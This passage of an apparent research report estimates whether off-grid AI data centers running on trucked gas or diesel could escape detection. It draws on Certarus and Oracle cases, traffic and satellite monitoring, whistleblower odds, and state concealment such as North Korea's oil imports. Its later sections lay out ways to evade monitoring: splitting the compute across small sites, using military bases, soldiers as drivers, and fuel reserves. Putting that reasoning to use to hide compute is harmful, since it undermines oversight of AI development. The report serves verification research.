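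In May 2026 Certarus said it would be the main gas supplier to a 60 MW data center in the Salt Lake City area, and that its new hub would be southeast of the city. The company said the contract would last until permanent infrastructure was in place, which Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Certarus Launches Utah CNG Hub for Hyperscale Data Center* takes to mean a pipeline.

| Announced | Generation | Deliveries start | Location given | Customer named |
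|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 50 MW | September 2025 | United States | No |
| April 2026 | 135 MW | Mid-2027 | None | No |
| May 2026 | 60 MW | May 2026 | Near Salt Lake City | No |

The day after the Utah announcement, Superior Plus's chief executive, Allan MacDonald, told investors on a call that Certarus had signed six data center contracts since September, together worth more than $350 million (MarketBeat, *Superior Plus Q1 2026 Earnings Report*, 2026). The 135 MW contract accounts for more than $300 million of that, leaving roughly $50 million for the other five.

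At $12 per MMBtu, the remaining $50 million buys only about 4.2 million MMBtu. The 50 MW and 60 MW sites would burn that much in about six months at full load, leaving nothing for the other three contracts. Both totals are minimums, so the remainder could be off by tens of millions of dollars. Still, the smaller contracts probably cover short periods or sites that run well below their stated capacity.

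Certarus's delivery volumes also suggest that the 50 MW site ran well below full load. In the first quarter of 2026, Certarus delivered 0.55 million MMBtu more than a year earlier, while 50 MW of engines at full load would have burned 0.92 million. MacDonald also mentioned higher volumes at oil and gas wells, which would account for some of the increase. Unless deliveries to other customers fell a lot, the site averaged less than 30 MW that quarter. That would be normal for a data center still installing and testing its equipment.

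### Checking the arithmetic against the 135 MW contract

The 135 MW contract is the best check on the calculations so far, because Superior Plus published the generating capacity, number of trailers, duration and revenue. At full load, gas engines would burn about 27,500 MMBtu a day (135 MW × 24 hours × 8.5 MMBtu/MWh), or 61 truckloads of 450 MMBtu. If each trailer held 510 MMBtu and emptied completely, the site would still need 54 deliveries a day. Each of the 200 trailers would make a delivery every 3.3 to 3.7 days.

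The site would burn about 25 million MMBtu over two and a half years, so $300 million works out to about $12 per MMBtu. The table shows how the results change if the site averages less than 135 MW.

| Average load | 135 MW (100%) | 108 MW (80%) | 81 MW (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas per day (MMBtu) | 27,500 | 22,000 | 16,500 |
| Loads per day | 61 | 49 | 37 |
| Days between deliveries by one trailer | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
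| Revenue per MMBtu | $12 | $15 | $20 |

The contract's total revenue of $300 million isn't enough to determine both the load and the price. Certarus's accounts suggest an average price of $11.67 per MMBtu excluding the gas itself, or about $14.70 with gas at $3. If the customer buys the gas separately, the generators would have to run at nearly full output for two and a half years to match the lower price. If the $300 million includes the gas, they would have to run at about 80 percent of full output to match the higher one.

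The second reading is more plausible, because generators rarely average 100 percent of their capacity and a large, steady customer should not have to pay more than the average price. The first could still be right if 135 MW is the load the site expects to draw, with spare generators on top. It could also be right if the customer is paying extra for reliability, as the trailer count suggests.

Two hundred trailers is far more than the deliveries require. With the gas source 300 km away, a trailer's round trip takes about 14 hours, so 61 loads a day would keep about 36 trailers in use. The other 164, if all stood full at the site or the hub, would hold more than two and a half days of fuel. A much longer haul would explain some of the extra trailers. At 1,000 km, about 86 would be in use even if relief drivers kept every truck moving. Some trailers will also be out for inspection or repair.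 The most likely explanation is a large reserve, since the data center has no pipeline to fall back on if deliveries stop.

Because of the reserve, the number of trailers is a poor measure of fuel use. An analyst who counted 200 trailers and assumed one daily delivery from each would estimate 90,000 MMBtu a day, enough for about 440 MW, which is more than three times the true capacity.

The reserve is also expensive. Even at the price of an older module, 200 trailers would cost about a third of the contract's expected revenue. In May, Certarus president Dale Winger said the company would probably buy a substantial number but hadn't decided how many. It placed its order with Hexagon Agility two months later.

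### Oracle's sites in Utah and Texas

Bloomberg reported on October 8, 2026, that Oracle had relied on trucked gas for more than a year at a data center project outside Salt Lake City. According to 鲍, Bloomberg's information on Utah came from people familiar with the matter. Stan, relaying the report, names Certarus as the supplier. Bloomberg appears to have been the first to publicly link Oracle with trucked gas.

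It isn't clear how much computing the Utah trucks powered. According to Stan's summary, trucked gas kept the site "running", while according to 鲍, it kept the project on schedule. A site that is still testing its generators can need daily truck deliveries but burn only a fraction of the gas it will use in full operation.

Oracle was also using trucked gas at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas. VoltaGrid, a company that builds gas power plants for data centers, supplied it. Oracle did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment, but soon afterward it thanked VoltaGrid on social media for finding a cost-effective way to power the computing its customers were waiting for. The Utah account, by contrast, relies on unnamed people.

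Vantage Data Centers, the developer of the Texas campus, announced the project in August 2025, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to power new Texas data center off the grid*. A fact sheet by Oracle (2025) from that September named the county, Vantage, VoltaGrid and the planned gas plant. Its pages are marked confidential and internal to Oracle, but the file is on the website of Jodey Arrington, the local congressman.

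Construction Owners reported 197 main engines and 13 spares, fewer than half of the more than 500 engines that Holbrook and colleagues list for the campus, so the earlier count probably covers a first stage. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* dates the land clearing to September 2025, and Cleanview found no public plan for a grid connection. The research group Epoch AI, which follows construction with satellite images and company statements, reported in *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) that no computing equipment had power as of July 8, 2026.

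It was much less obvious that the fuel arrived by truck. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Energy Transfer to Supply VoltaGrid Powering Oracle's 2.3-GW AI Data Centers* describes a plan to run VoltaGrid's plants for Oracle on gas from the pipelines of Energy Transfer, a large American pipeline company, so an analyst who knew the campus's owner, tenant and engine maker could reasonably have assumed that its gas came through a pipe. If Epoch AI was right about July, the trucks were supplying either construction and testing or a first block of chips that started after that date.

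### Whether the Utah contracts are Oracle's

Bloomberg's report and the 60 MW contract both concern Certarus and a data center near Salt Lake City, but the dates do not fit a single supply. Deliveries under the contract were due to start in May 2026, only five months before Bloomberg described an operation that was already more than a year old.

The 50 MW contract fits better. Certarus announced it 13 months before Bloomberg's report, when equipment was already moving, and it was also meant to last until a pipeline arrived. But Certarus did not name the state. When it announced the Salt Lake City hub the following May, it called this expanding "into Utah", which would be odd if it had been delivering there since the previous autumn. MacDonald likewise told investors that Certarus might not have gone to Salt Lake City without data centers.

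Certarus could have served Utah before it had a hub there, either with portable compressors or by trucking gas in from a neighboring state. The 60 MW contract might then be a larger second stage at the same site, with a nearby hub to shorten the trips. That would reconcile the dates, but Certarus described the contract as a new award for a project that had not yet started up.

A third possibility is a contract that Certarus mentioned only in passing. On Superior Plus's call about the third quarter of 2025, recorded by AllMind AI, MacDonald counted two new data center contracts. One was presumably the 50 MW contract, and the other could be Oracle's.

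Judging by the dates, the 50 MW contract is most likely for Oracle's site, and the 60 MW contract is for either an expansion or a separate customer. If so, Certarus could have delivered up to 9,000 truckloads to the site in the 400 days before Bloomberg named Oracle. The real number was probably much lower, because this estimate assumes full load from the first day.

### What permits showed in Utah

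An Oracle data center in Salt Lake County already had state approval for diesel generators, according to Larsen (2026) in *Utah's massive data centers seek to build new power sources*. These were emergency units at a grid-connected site, so the permit did not indicate a gas plant supplied by truck. The permit may also be for a different building from the one with the gas plant.

A tenant's name often doesn't appear in a site's permits. Oracle is a tenant at Project Jupiter, and Vantage is building the Shackelford County campus. Anyone looking for Oracle in permit records would have to search for the landlord or the power company instead.

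Records can describe a data center's power supply in detail without naming its user, as they do for Novva's campus in West Jordan, south of Salt Lake City. Novva, a data center company, won approval for a 200 MW gas plant there in December 2024. By 2025 it had a hyperscale customer that wanted to move in as soon as possible, but its permits limited its diesel generators to 42 hours a year. Grist obtained a letter in which Novva asked the federal government to let it run 96 diesel generators without limits for two years. Grist's article, *These data center developers asked Trump for an exemption from pollution rules*, which Worth reprinted, does not name the customer.

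The location of Novva's campus and its customer's urgency are consistent with the customer being Oracle, but they don't prove it. Neither Grist nor Larsen connects Novva with Certarus or trucked gas. At the time of Grist's article, the campus was getting most of its power from the grid.

An analyst could still have narrowed the likely sites to at most 17. The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026) counted 48 data centers operating in Utah in April 2026 and seven under construction. The ten largest had 735 MW of the more than 920 MW in operation, so the other 38 averaged about 5 MW each. A 60 MW site was therefore almost certainly one of the ten largest or one of the seven under construction, and some of those 17 are far from Salt Lake City.

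An analyst could have visited the remaining sites in a few days. A 60 MW site at full load needs about 27 truckloads of CNG a day, and the trailers are easy to tell apart from a construction company's dump trucks. But an analyst would have had little reason to look before Certarus announced that such a site existed.

### Project Jupiter's missing pipeline

Oracle was still considering using trucks at Project Jupiter when the possibility became public. The campus depends on Green Chile, a 17-mile pipeline that Energy Transfer wants to build across state land in New Mexico. The state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March 2026 and again on July 15. D'Ammassa (2026) reported in *NM land commissioner rejects Project Jupiter pipeline request for second time* that she cited environmental concerns and the small revenue the state would earn.

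In August an Energy Transfer subsidiary told federal regulators that the pipeline would start on February 1, 2027, instead of August 15, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). The state has refused the original route twice, and the company is looking for another, so Holbrook and colleagues' forecast of April or May 2027 seems more realistic.

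Oracle warned regulators in May that a delay would endanger the project. In September it sent the developer a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events outside its control may excuse it from a contract. According to 鲍, the notice could spare Oracle some of its payments if the delay continues.

In April Oracle (2026) announced that fuel cells would replace the gas turbines and diesel generators planned for the campus, partly to protect local air quality. That earlier decision made the delay harder to work around because the fuel cells need gas. Diesel generators could have powered the first buildings without a pipeline, if the air permit allowed it.

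Trucks don't need the land commissioner's permission to use public roads. Bloomberg reported on October 8 that Oracle was considering trucking in gas so that the first part of the campus could start before the pipeline was ready. Two days later, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reported that the project still had no gas supply and that Oracle was still considering the idea. At SemiAnalysis's estimated rate of one truckload every 40 minutes, or 36 a day, supplying 100 MW for a month would take about 1,100 truckloads.

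Oracle's name became public more than a year after trucks began delivering gas in Utah, but in New Mexico it became public before any decision to use trucks. The difference is due to the public dispute already under way over Project Jupiter in New Mexico, not to truck traffic. The dispute involved two refusals by an elected official and filings with federal regulators, and local reporters followed each step.

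### Commercial discretion

The suppliers had more to gain than their customers from talking about trucked gas. Superior Plus's shares rose more than 10 percent on the morning it announced the 135 MW contract, BNN Bloomberg reported, and Certarus wants other data center developers to know that it can do this work. Oracle's shares fell 5.5 percent on the day of Bloomberg's report, their largest one-day fall since July. Investors could read trucked gas as a sign of late pipelines and expensive power.

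In an ordinary commercial compromise, the supplier could announce the megawatts, the dates and sometimes the revenue, but kept the customer's name and the site's address private. None of these companies needed to hide a data center from a government, and Oracle even drew attention to its Texas supplier after a reporter asked about it.

The 13 months between the first announcement and Bloomberg's report are therefore weak evidence that a site could stay secret for a year. There is little sign that anyone was looking hard for Oracle's site during that time, so a determined search might have found it much sooner. On the other hand, Certarus said publicly from the start that its customer was a data center. An operator with something to hide would forbid its supplier to announce the contract, and an analyst would then have to discover both that the site existed and what it was for.

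Such an operator would find it harder to keep everyone who knew from talking. Hauling CNG 300 km to a 50 MW site takes about 23 driver shifts a day at full load, and dispatchers, compressor crews and the supplier's managers also know where the gas goes. Bloomberg learned about the Utah project from people who knew of it, without needing satellite images or truck counts.

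## Would anyone notice the trucks?

Trucks carrying fuel to a 100 MW site drive past many people and probably several cameras. Whether anyone finds them odd depends mostly on the road. Forty-five gas trailers a day would stand out on a quiet country road but not on a highway. Working out that the fuel powers AI chips is harder still. In recent cases, outsiders learned this kind of fact from an insider, a company announcement or an aircraft sent to look.

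### What the roads record

Fuel trucks carry numbered placards, usually 1202 or 1993 for diesel, so that firefighters know what is inside. A passer-by can identify the cargo from the placard but not the destination, so a diesel tanker going to a data center looks just like one going to a truck stop. CNG trailers are much rarer, so people are more likely to wonder about them.

Traffic counters are sensors in or beside the road. California has more than 40,000 counting stations on its freeways, and most can report every five minutes, according to *Detecting Moving Vehicles on Sentinel-2 Imagery Using Semi-Automatic Labeling* (Buthmann, Poucin and Anger, 2026). On minor roads, American agencies typically set up a temporary counter for a day or two every few years. A 100 MW site that runs on CNG adds 91 truck passages a day. That would be an obvious jump on a minor road if a counter were in place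 at the time. On a freeway with 10,000 trucks a day, it is an increase of less than 1 percent, well within normal day-to-day variation.

License-plate readers are more informative because they record which vehicle passed, where and when. A search of their records could show the same 30 trucks passing one junction several times a day, all year. But police normally search for a particular plate, and many departments delete the records within weeks or months.

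Many trucks also record their own positions. Most long-haul drivers in the United States must keep electronic logs, which store the truck's location at least once an hour while it moves. Navigation companies collect similar data from vehicles that use their services. *Vehicle speed dataset for the major European road network* (Adamiak, Fendrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that this data covers only the vehicles that report, and that commercial licenses usually restrict who can use it.

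An investigator with access to these records and one truck's plate number could probably find out within a day where the truck unloads, but nobody has a reason to look without a plate number or some other lead.

### Trucks in satellite images

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land about every five days, and anyone can download the images for free. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 meters. *Detecting Moving Trucks on Roads Using Sentinel-2 Data* (Fisser, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) reports that a European truck fills at most a quarter of a pixel.

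The method can still find trucks because the camera records blue, green and red light about half a second apart. A truck at 80 km/h moves about 11 meters between one color and the next, so it appears in the image as a short rainbow. The method detects only trucks moving fairly fast, so it misses any that are parked or slowing down for a gate.

Fisser and colleagues measured the satellite method's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of real trucks that a method finds with the share of its detections that are real. The average score was 0.74 out of a possible 1, with a low of 0.36 in Kenya and a high of 0.88 in Poland. They also compared the results with 26 counting stations in Germany. The satellite count was too low on 81 percent of the dates, but it tended to rise and fall with the true count. They conclude that the method can show where truck traffic is heavier or lighter,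 but can't give accurate totals.

Newer studies are broader but have the same limits. Buthmann and colleagues scored 0.53 on a harder task, marking the pixels of all moving vehicles instead of just trucks. Adamiak and colleagues recorded 32.8 million vehicles on about 209,000 km of major European roads between 2022 and 2026. Each record is a single late-morning sighting that isn't linked to any other sighting of the same vehicle, so the data can't show where a truck went.

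A single image also shows very few of the fuel trucks. If a 100 MW CNG site is 50 km from its source and the trucks average 72 km/h, only two or three are on the road at any moment. If that road is a freeway that carries 10,000 trucks a day, about 290 trucks are on the same 50 km. An analyst could average many images to find a smaller change, as Buthmann and colleagues did when they recovered the weekend drop in California's traffic from a year of images. But they measured a whole state, which is much easier than measuring one road.

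Sharper images make individual trucks easy to count. The company Planet photographs nearly all land every day with 3-meter pixels and takes images with half-meter pixels on request, according to *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (2024). *Truck Traffic Monitoring with Satellite Images* (Kaack, 2019) estimates a road's average daily truck traffic from high-resolution images, although each image captures only one moment.

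Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometers, so photographing all of it once would cost about $120 million even at the lowest price. A government with its own satellites doesn't have to buy images, but it still needs a way to decide which trucks are worth examining.

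Images are more useful once an analyst has a site to examine. If each tanker stays for 45 minutes, about half of all images of a 100 MW diesel site would show at least one. Trailers are easier to see at a CNG site, because about six are always connected and others stand in reserve.

Even so, the Federation of American Scientists considers vehicles a weak sign of activity at a finished data center. Its guide says a large building with only trucks or loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. An analyst following that rule could mistake a yard of gas trailers for a logistics depot, unless the generators and cooling equipment were also visible.

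### Busy gates and quiet roads

Twenty truckloads of diesel a day would supply about 100 MW, and 50 truckloads of CNG would supply about 110 MW. A CNG site of about 400 MW would need 180 truckloads a day. The table gives rough figures for places where trucks are already common.

| Place | Loaded trucks per day |
|---|---|
| Quiet rural road | 20 |
| Shale well during fracturing | 35–40, for about four weeks |
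| Average American fuel terminal | 46 |
| Average American quarry | 75 on working days |
| CNG loading plant in Pennsylvania | Up to 100 |
| Warehouse of 500,000 square feet | 125 |

These figures are estimates, and individual sites vary widely. The terminal figure comes from dividing the 22 million truckloads of fuel that Americans use each year by roughly 1,300 terminals. The quarry figure assumes that about 3,500 quarries ship 1.5 billion tonnes of stone a year in 23-tonne loads. Fracturing a shale well can take around 1,000 truckloads, mostly of water and sand.

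The warehouse figure is based on a rule of thumb of one truck passage a day for every 2,000 square feet. It is similar to the 150 trucks that the head of the data center developer DataOne mentioned for a small Amazon logistics center, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center*. The Pennsylvania figure is the planned maximum for a plant that Xpress Natural Gas (XNG) was building, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Major CNG Virtual Pipeline Coming to Susquehanna County, PA* (2017).

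By these figures, 20 or 50 loads a day would be normal for many industrial sites. Even 180 is only about 50% more than a large warehouse receives. On a road that also serves quarries and warehouses, that many fuel trucks could pass without their number seeming strange.

The trucks would be easier to notice on a rural road. Suppose 400 vehicles use the road each day, and 40 of them are trucks. Each fuel load adds two truck passages, one in each direction, so 20 loads a day would double the truck traffic and 50 would raise it to three and a half times the old level. With 180 loads, truck traffic would be ten times the old level, and a truck would pass about every four minutes.

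Most quarries are quiet at night and on Sundays, but a data center burns fuel all the time and may need deliveries then too. An operator with enough storage can limit deliveries to working hours, which is much easier with diesel than with CNG.

### The gas trucks of central New York

The closest precedent for a large fuel supply by truck is a 133-mile route from Pennsylvania to Manheim, New York, where XNG was delivering CNG into a pipeline in 2017. Marcellus Drilling News reported the volume as 50 million cubic feet a day, which would fuel about 250 MW of gas engines.

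People along the route noticed the trucks. Kevlin, in *Pro, Cons Aired Over XNG Trucks*, describes a meeting in Richfield Springs that drew 106 people. One woman said a hundred trucks passed her house every day. Fish (2018), in *'Bomb Truck' Crusade Grew Out Of Frack Fight*, describes Bill Huston, a volunteer who had made himself the local authority on the trucks and whose home was full of computers and camera equipment.

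Estimates of the number of trucks varied widely. Huston and another activist estimated 143 a day. An environmental group's president said there could be as many as 200 vehicle trips, while XNG said there were usually fewer than 30, according to Planetizen's *Law of Unintended Consequences Backfires on Anti-Pipeline Activists*. The activists may have calculated their figure instead of counting trucks, since it matches the published volume of 50 million cubic feet divided by 350,000, about the capacity of a large trailer at the time. Recording traffic at one junction for a week would have settled the question.

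In a comment below Kevlin's article, a resident wrote that the trucks sped past 20 to 25 times a day and that only the article had explained what they carried. Another reader, in Cobleskill, complained of trucks and metallic hammering at about three in the morning, and said there was nothing to see at the site in daylight.

DeSmog's *Virtual Pipelines* (2019) reported that federal energy statisticians had not counted the companies that truck gas or mapped where they operated. New York's utility regulator told a resident that it had no authority over these companies. Many environmental groups seemed unaware that the business existed.

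The industry ran its trucks on open roads, made no attempt at secrecy, and could have supplied a 250 MW data center. Its experience is good evidence that neighbors notice heavy truck traffic on rural roads and that their complaints can stay local for years. Opponents of the trucks also already knew where the gas was going, because XNG's plant at Manheim was public knowledge.

### How quickly neighbors react to a power plant

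Neighbors can react within days when a site is loud. The off-grid Virginia site that switched to diesel for a day on July 16, 2026, is a Vantage data center in Sterling. Greg Pirio, who lives nearby, measured 60 decibels at his property line, above the county's nighttime limit of 55. He went to stay with his daughter because the air was hurting his lungs, according to *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* (Williams, 2026).

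Pirio also complained to the head of Virginia's environmental agency, who replied that the agency had no power to stop the generators in an emergency. By July 21, the local press had reported the episode, and a county supervisor had announced a plan to look for ways to regulate backup generators.

Five days is fast, but these neighbors were already angry. *One obstacle for Trump's AI power pledge* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that months earlier, people half a mile away could hear the whine of the site's eight gas turbines. The local congressman, whose district has dozens of data centers, said he heard more complaints about this one than any other. Everyone also knew the building was a data center. The case shows how fast people respond to noise and fumes from a known data center, but it is weak evidence of how fast they would identify an unknown one.

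Neighbors heard the site before county officials understood how it was powered. Vantage's plans had described the turbines as a temporary source of power. The vice chair of the county board told Wittenberg that officials did not realize the data center was running entirely on its own power until he toured it, when it was already operating. Pirio said in D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom* that nobody had mentioned an on-site power plant before the project won approval.

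A data center in Vineland, New Jersey, is a better test, because its neighbors didn't know what they were hearing. Maintenance logs suggest its first gas generators started in October 2025, and one couple less than a mile away had complained about the noise since November, according to KQ2. In April 2026 a neighbor told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the noise sounded like running generators. DataOne, the developer, said any noise came from construction.

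In August the newsroom Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site and found at least 45 of its 62 generators running without permits, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *One Of East Coast's Largest Datacenters Accused Of 'Violating Federal Law'* (2026). Neighbors had noticed the noise within about a month, but it took ten months for someone to publish proof of its source.

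Residents learned that the building was a data center only after construction had begun, when a $19.4 billion deal to supply Microsoft with computing became public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft-backed AI data center faces backlash over 62 unpermitted gas turbines*. An operator that wanted secrecy would not announce such a deal.

Generator noise also travels a much shorter distance than the trucks do. The area within half a mile of a site is about 2 square kilometers, which might hold 3,000 people in a suburb and nobody in a desert. The trucks may still have to drive through towns 100 km away, so choosing a remote site means fewer people hear the generators but not necessarily that fewer people see the trucks.

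### Telling a data center from a mine or factory

Observers can often tell a data center from other large fuel users by what leaves the site, though not by fuel consumption alone. A 100 MW data center running on diesel takes in about 540 tonnes of fuel a day, and almost everything that comes out is exhaust and heat. A mine sends out ore or metal, a food factory sends out food, a fuel terminal sends its fuel out again, and a remote power plant has lines running to its customers.

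Steady demand is a weaker clue. A data center that trains models burns nearly the same amount of fuel in every season and on every day of the week. Steady demand rules out farms, construction projects and seasonal factories, but it rules out little heavy industry, because some mines and smelters also run nonstop all year.

Bitcoin mines are the hardest sites to tell apart from AI data centers. Both fill buildings with computers that run day and night, and both turn fuel into heat without shipping a product. Some bitcoin miners already run generators at gas wells. The two would look much alike from the road, so an investigator would need to go inside or find evidence about the chips, network connections or staff.

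Experience helps people recognize data centers in the easier cases. *Virginia is for … data centers?* (Murphy and Feng, 2025) describes a row of plain buildings that could pass for warehouses. Elena Schlossberg, a local activist, can identify them from a mile away by their lines of diesel generators. That works in northern Virginia, where data centers are common, but someone who saw the same generators beside a mine in Nevada would reasonably assume they powered the mine.

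### Searching a whole country

The argument that ordinary industry hides such a site in plain sight is strongest when nobody knows where to look. Suppose a country has five hidden data centers of 100 MW each, and 20,000 ordinary sites that receive at least 20 truckloads of something every day. An analyst applies three tests, whose error rates are invented for this example:

- Most of the loads are fuel. This is true of 10 percent of ordinary sites, and the analyst correctly recognizes 90 percent of the hidden ones.
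- The fuel arrives all year and no matching product leaves. Of the sites still on the list, 5 percent of the ordinary ones and 80 percent of the hidden ones pass.
- A satellite image shows large cooling equipment. Here 10 percent of the remaining ordinary sites and 90 percent of the hidden ones pass.

| Stage | Hidden sites left | Ordinary sites left | Chance that a listed site is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
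| Start | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| After the fuel test | 4.5 | 2,000 | 1 in 445 |
| After the product test | 3.6 | 100 | 1 in 29 |
| After the cooling test | 3.2 | 10 | 1 in 4 |

False leads are a serious problem when analysts rely on any single clue, but combining clues greatly reduces the problem. After the first test, more than 99 percent of the sites on the list would be false leads. After all three, inspectors could visit 13 sites and expect to find three of the five hidden data centers.

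The second test takes the most work. Watching each of the 2,000 fuel-burning sites for two weeks would take one team about 77 years, or 77 teams one year. A government could do the same job far faster with fuel sales records or plate-reader data, if it can get them.

The tests may also produce false positives at the same sites. A metal refinery could burn fuel all year, ship its product by rail, where a road camera would miss it, and have large cooling towers. If many ordinary sites resemble it, the final list will contain far more than ten sites. If 20 percent of ordinary sites passed the second test instead of 5 percent, inspectors would have to visit about 43 sites to find the same three data centers.

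A tip improves the odds of finding a hidden data center far more than a better test does. If a driver reports one in a county with 20 candidate sites, each site starts with a 1 in 20 chance of being the data center, instead of 1 in 4,000. An investigator could check all 20 in a few weeks without satellite images. Truck traffic is therefore much more useful for checking a tip than for searching a whole country.

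### Drivers, suppliers and crashes

The opposite argument is that constant fuel deliveries can't be hidden from the people who handle them. A driver who brings gas to the same gate five times a day knows that the site is still burning it, and can see whether anything leaves the site. Supplying 100 MW with CNG from 300 km away takes about 64 drivers. Dispatchers, compressor crews and site staff could plausibly bring the total to 150.

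If each of them had a 1 percent chance per year of telling someone who acts on it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 78 percent within one year and 99 percent within three. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, those figures would be 14 percent and 36 percent. Nobody knows the right figure, but it surely depends on what the staff believe they are doing, because a driver who thinks the site is an ordinary factory has no secret to reveal.

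Rewards could make people more likely to report the trucks. Wasil and colleagues list local residents, employees and contractors as possible whistleblowers under an AI agreement. They cite the American program that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. A similar reward for reporting hidden data centers might work well for fuel drivers, because they would only need to know that unexplained fuel deliveries were worth reporting.

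Crashes also involve outsiders whom the operator didn't choose. Federal records listed nine XNG crashes in New York between September 2017 and DeSmog's article in May 2019. Activists estimated that XNG moved 143 loads a day, which works out to about one crash per 9,700 loads. XNG put the number at fewer than 30 a day, which works out to at least one crash per 2,000 loads. A 100 MW site receives about 16,500 loads of CNG a year, so at those rates a similar route would have about two to eight crashes a year. Shorter trips on better roads should have fewer.

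When a gas truck overturned near Cobleskill in March 2019, emergency workers evacuated five homes and police wrote a report. But DeSmog couldn't learn where the gas was going, because the trucking company didn't answer. Local firefighters were probably better informed, because XNG had invited emergency workers to its Manheim plant and trained them for six hours before the first crash that Kevlin describes.

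Dozens of people will therefore probably know about the deliveries, but a government looking for AI chips is less likely to hear about them. This fits what happened at Oracle's Utah site, where trucks came and went for more than a year before Bloomberg named the company. Someone with the relevant knowledge would still need a reason to contact someone who cares about it.

### One large site or ten small ones

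Splitting the load among smaller sites makes each one harder to recognize. A 500 MW data center running on diesel needs 105 tankers a day, while each of ten 50 MW sites needs ten or eleven. Counting trips in both directions, one of the smaller sites would add about 21 truck passages a day to the rural road that has 40. Neighbors might notice the increase but would find it easier to explain than the larger site's traffic. Wasil and colleagues accept that remote monitoring works less well when an operator spreads computing over several smaller sites. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that small data centers can occupy ordinary buildings and lack the distinctive features of large ones.

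But the national total is still 105 tankers a day, and almost everything else multiplies. Ten sites need ten buildings, ten sets of generators and cooling equipment, and ten groups of technicians working around the clock. They also need fast network links if they train one model together. Each site has its own neighbors, who may complain.

Which effect is larger depends on how much harder each site becomes to find. Suppose the single 500 MW site has a 60 percent chance of being discovered each year, and each of the ten smaller ones has a 15 percent chance. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that someone finds at least one of the ten is 80 percent, so dividing the load raises the chance of discovery. Dividing it lowers that chance only if each small site has less than about a 9 percent chance of being found.

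The operator loses much less from each discovery, though. On average, investigators would find 15 percent of the computing in a year if it were divided, compared with 60 percent if it were all at one site. One discovery is enough to prove cheating under an agreement that treats any hidden data center as a violation. But if the aim is to stop a training run, finding one site in ten may only slow it down.

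Discoveries are unlikely to be independent, because the ten sites probably share fuel suppliers, equipment makers, engineers or a source of money. Investigators who find one site can use its contracts to look for the rest. Using entirely separate suppliers and staff for each site would remove those links but involve even more companies and people. Dividing the load works well against satellite analysts who look for big sites, but much less well once investigators have found one site and can read its invoices.

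## When a government is doing the hiding

A government that hides a data center, or protects a company that is hiding one, controls most of the records that could expose the site. It can keep the building permit secret, exempt the fuel from tax and order the supplier to publish nothing. The people looking for the site are foreign intelligence officers or treaty inspectors, who can't ask a local permit office for its records.

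In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect the main threat to come from capable, well-funded states. They would rather track AI chips than search for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips. Monitoring fuel deliveries would then be useful mainly for finding chips that the tracking has missed.

### Soldiers, bases and reserves

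A state can send the fuel to a military base, where tankers already arrive regularly and guards keep strangers away from the gate. Soldiers can drive the trucks. A 100 MW diesel site 300 km from its terminal needs 21 driver shifts a day, which takes about 30 drivers. An army can pick that many reliable people and punish any who talk. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy measures and a small organization among the ways to defeat whistleblowers.

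The state can also use fuel it already has. A three-month training run at 50 MW burns about 180,000 barrels of diesel, which a government with large military reserves could take from its own tanks. Fuel sales would not rise until it refilled them.

Hiding the site from above is harder. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an operator could build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. But diesel engines need air. A 100 MW plant takes in at least 7,500 tonnes of it a day and releases it as hot exhaust. An underground plant therefore needs large shafts, while a data center powered through a buried cable needs none for exhaust.

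An intelligence service has tools that reporters lack, such as spy satellites, intercepted calls and paid informants, and it probably watches the major military bases already. But an analyst who sees extra fuel tankers at an armored division's base will first assume the fuel is for tanks rather than an AI data center.

### North Korea's oil imports

North Korea is a useful test of how well outsiders can measure a closed country's fuel supply. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* still caps its imports of refined oil products at 500,000 barrels a year from all countries combined. A 50 MW diesel site would burn about 730,000 barrels a year, nearly 50% more than the cap. The whole allowance would run only 34 MW, leaving none of it for the country's trucks and tractors.

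Actual imports are much higher. South Korea's intelligence agency estimates that refined oil from China and Russia came to more than seven times the cap in 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *South Korean lawmaker says North Korea evaded U.N. sanctions* (2026). That is at least 3.5 million barrels, enough to generate about 240 MW. The BBC's *Satellite images show Russia giving N Korea oil, breaking sanctions* (2024) puts North Korea's consumption at nine million barrels a year. That figure presumably includes fuel made from imported crude oil, which has a separate cap of four million barrels.

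The best-known breach began at Vostochny, a port in Russia's Far East, where satellite images first showed a North Korean tanker loading on March 7, 2024. The Financial Times reported the shipments 19 days later, using images it had analyzed with RUSI, a London defense institute. RUSI also published its own account, *Blood and Oil*, by Byrne, Byrne and Terzi. The White House accused Russia in early May, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *U.S. White House* (2024).

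By November the Open Source Centre, a British research group, had counted 43 tanker visits. The ships had switched off their tracking signals, but the researchers knew each ship's capacity and could see how low it sat in the water. They estimated that the tankers left about 90 percent full and carried more than a million barrels in total. Clouds hid the port for all of August, so the BBC describes the total as a minimum.

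Russia also sent fuel by rail, and the public learned the details much later. IStories' *Leaked Russian Records Reveal Obscure Firms Helping Bust North Korean Oil Sanctions* (2025) used leaked customs records to document at least 315,000 barrels in 2024, about 43 percent of what a 50 MW site would burn in a year. One of the largest exporters was officially a beer seller and received payment through companies in the United Arab Emirates. The United States knew part of this earlier, since it had sanctioned one of the North Korean recipients in December 2024.

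| Deliveries | Main evidence | Time from delivery to publication |
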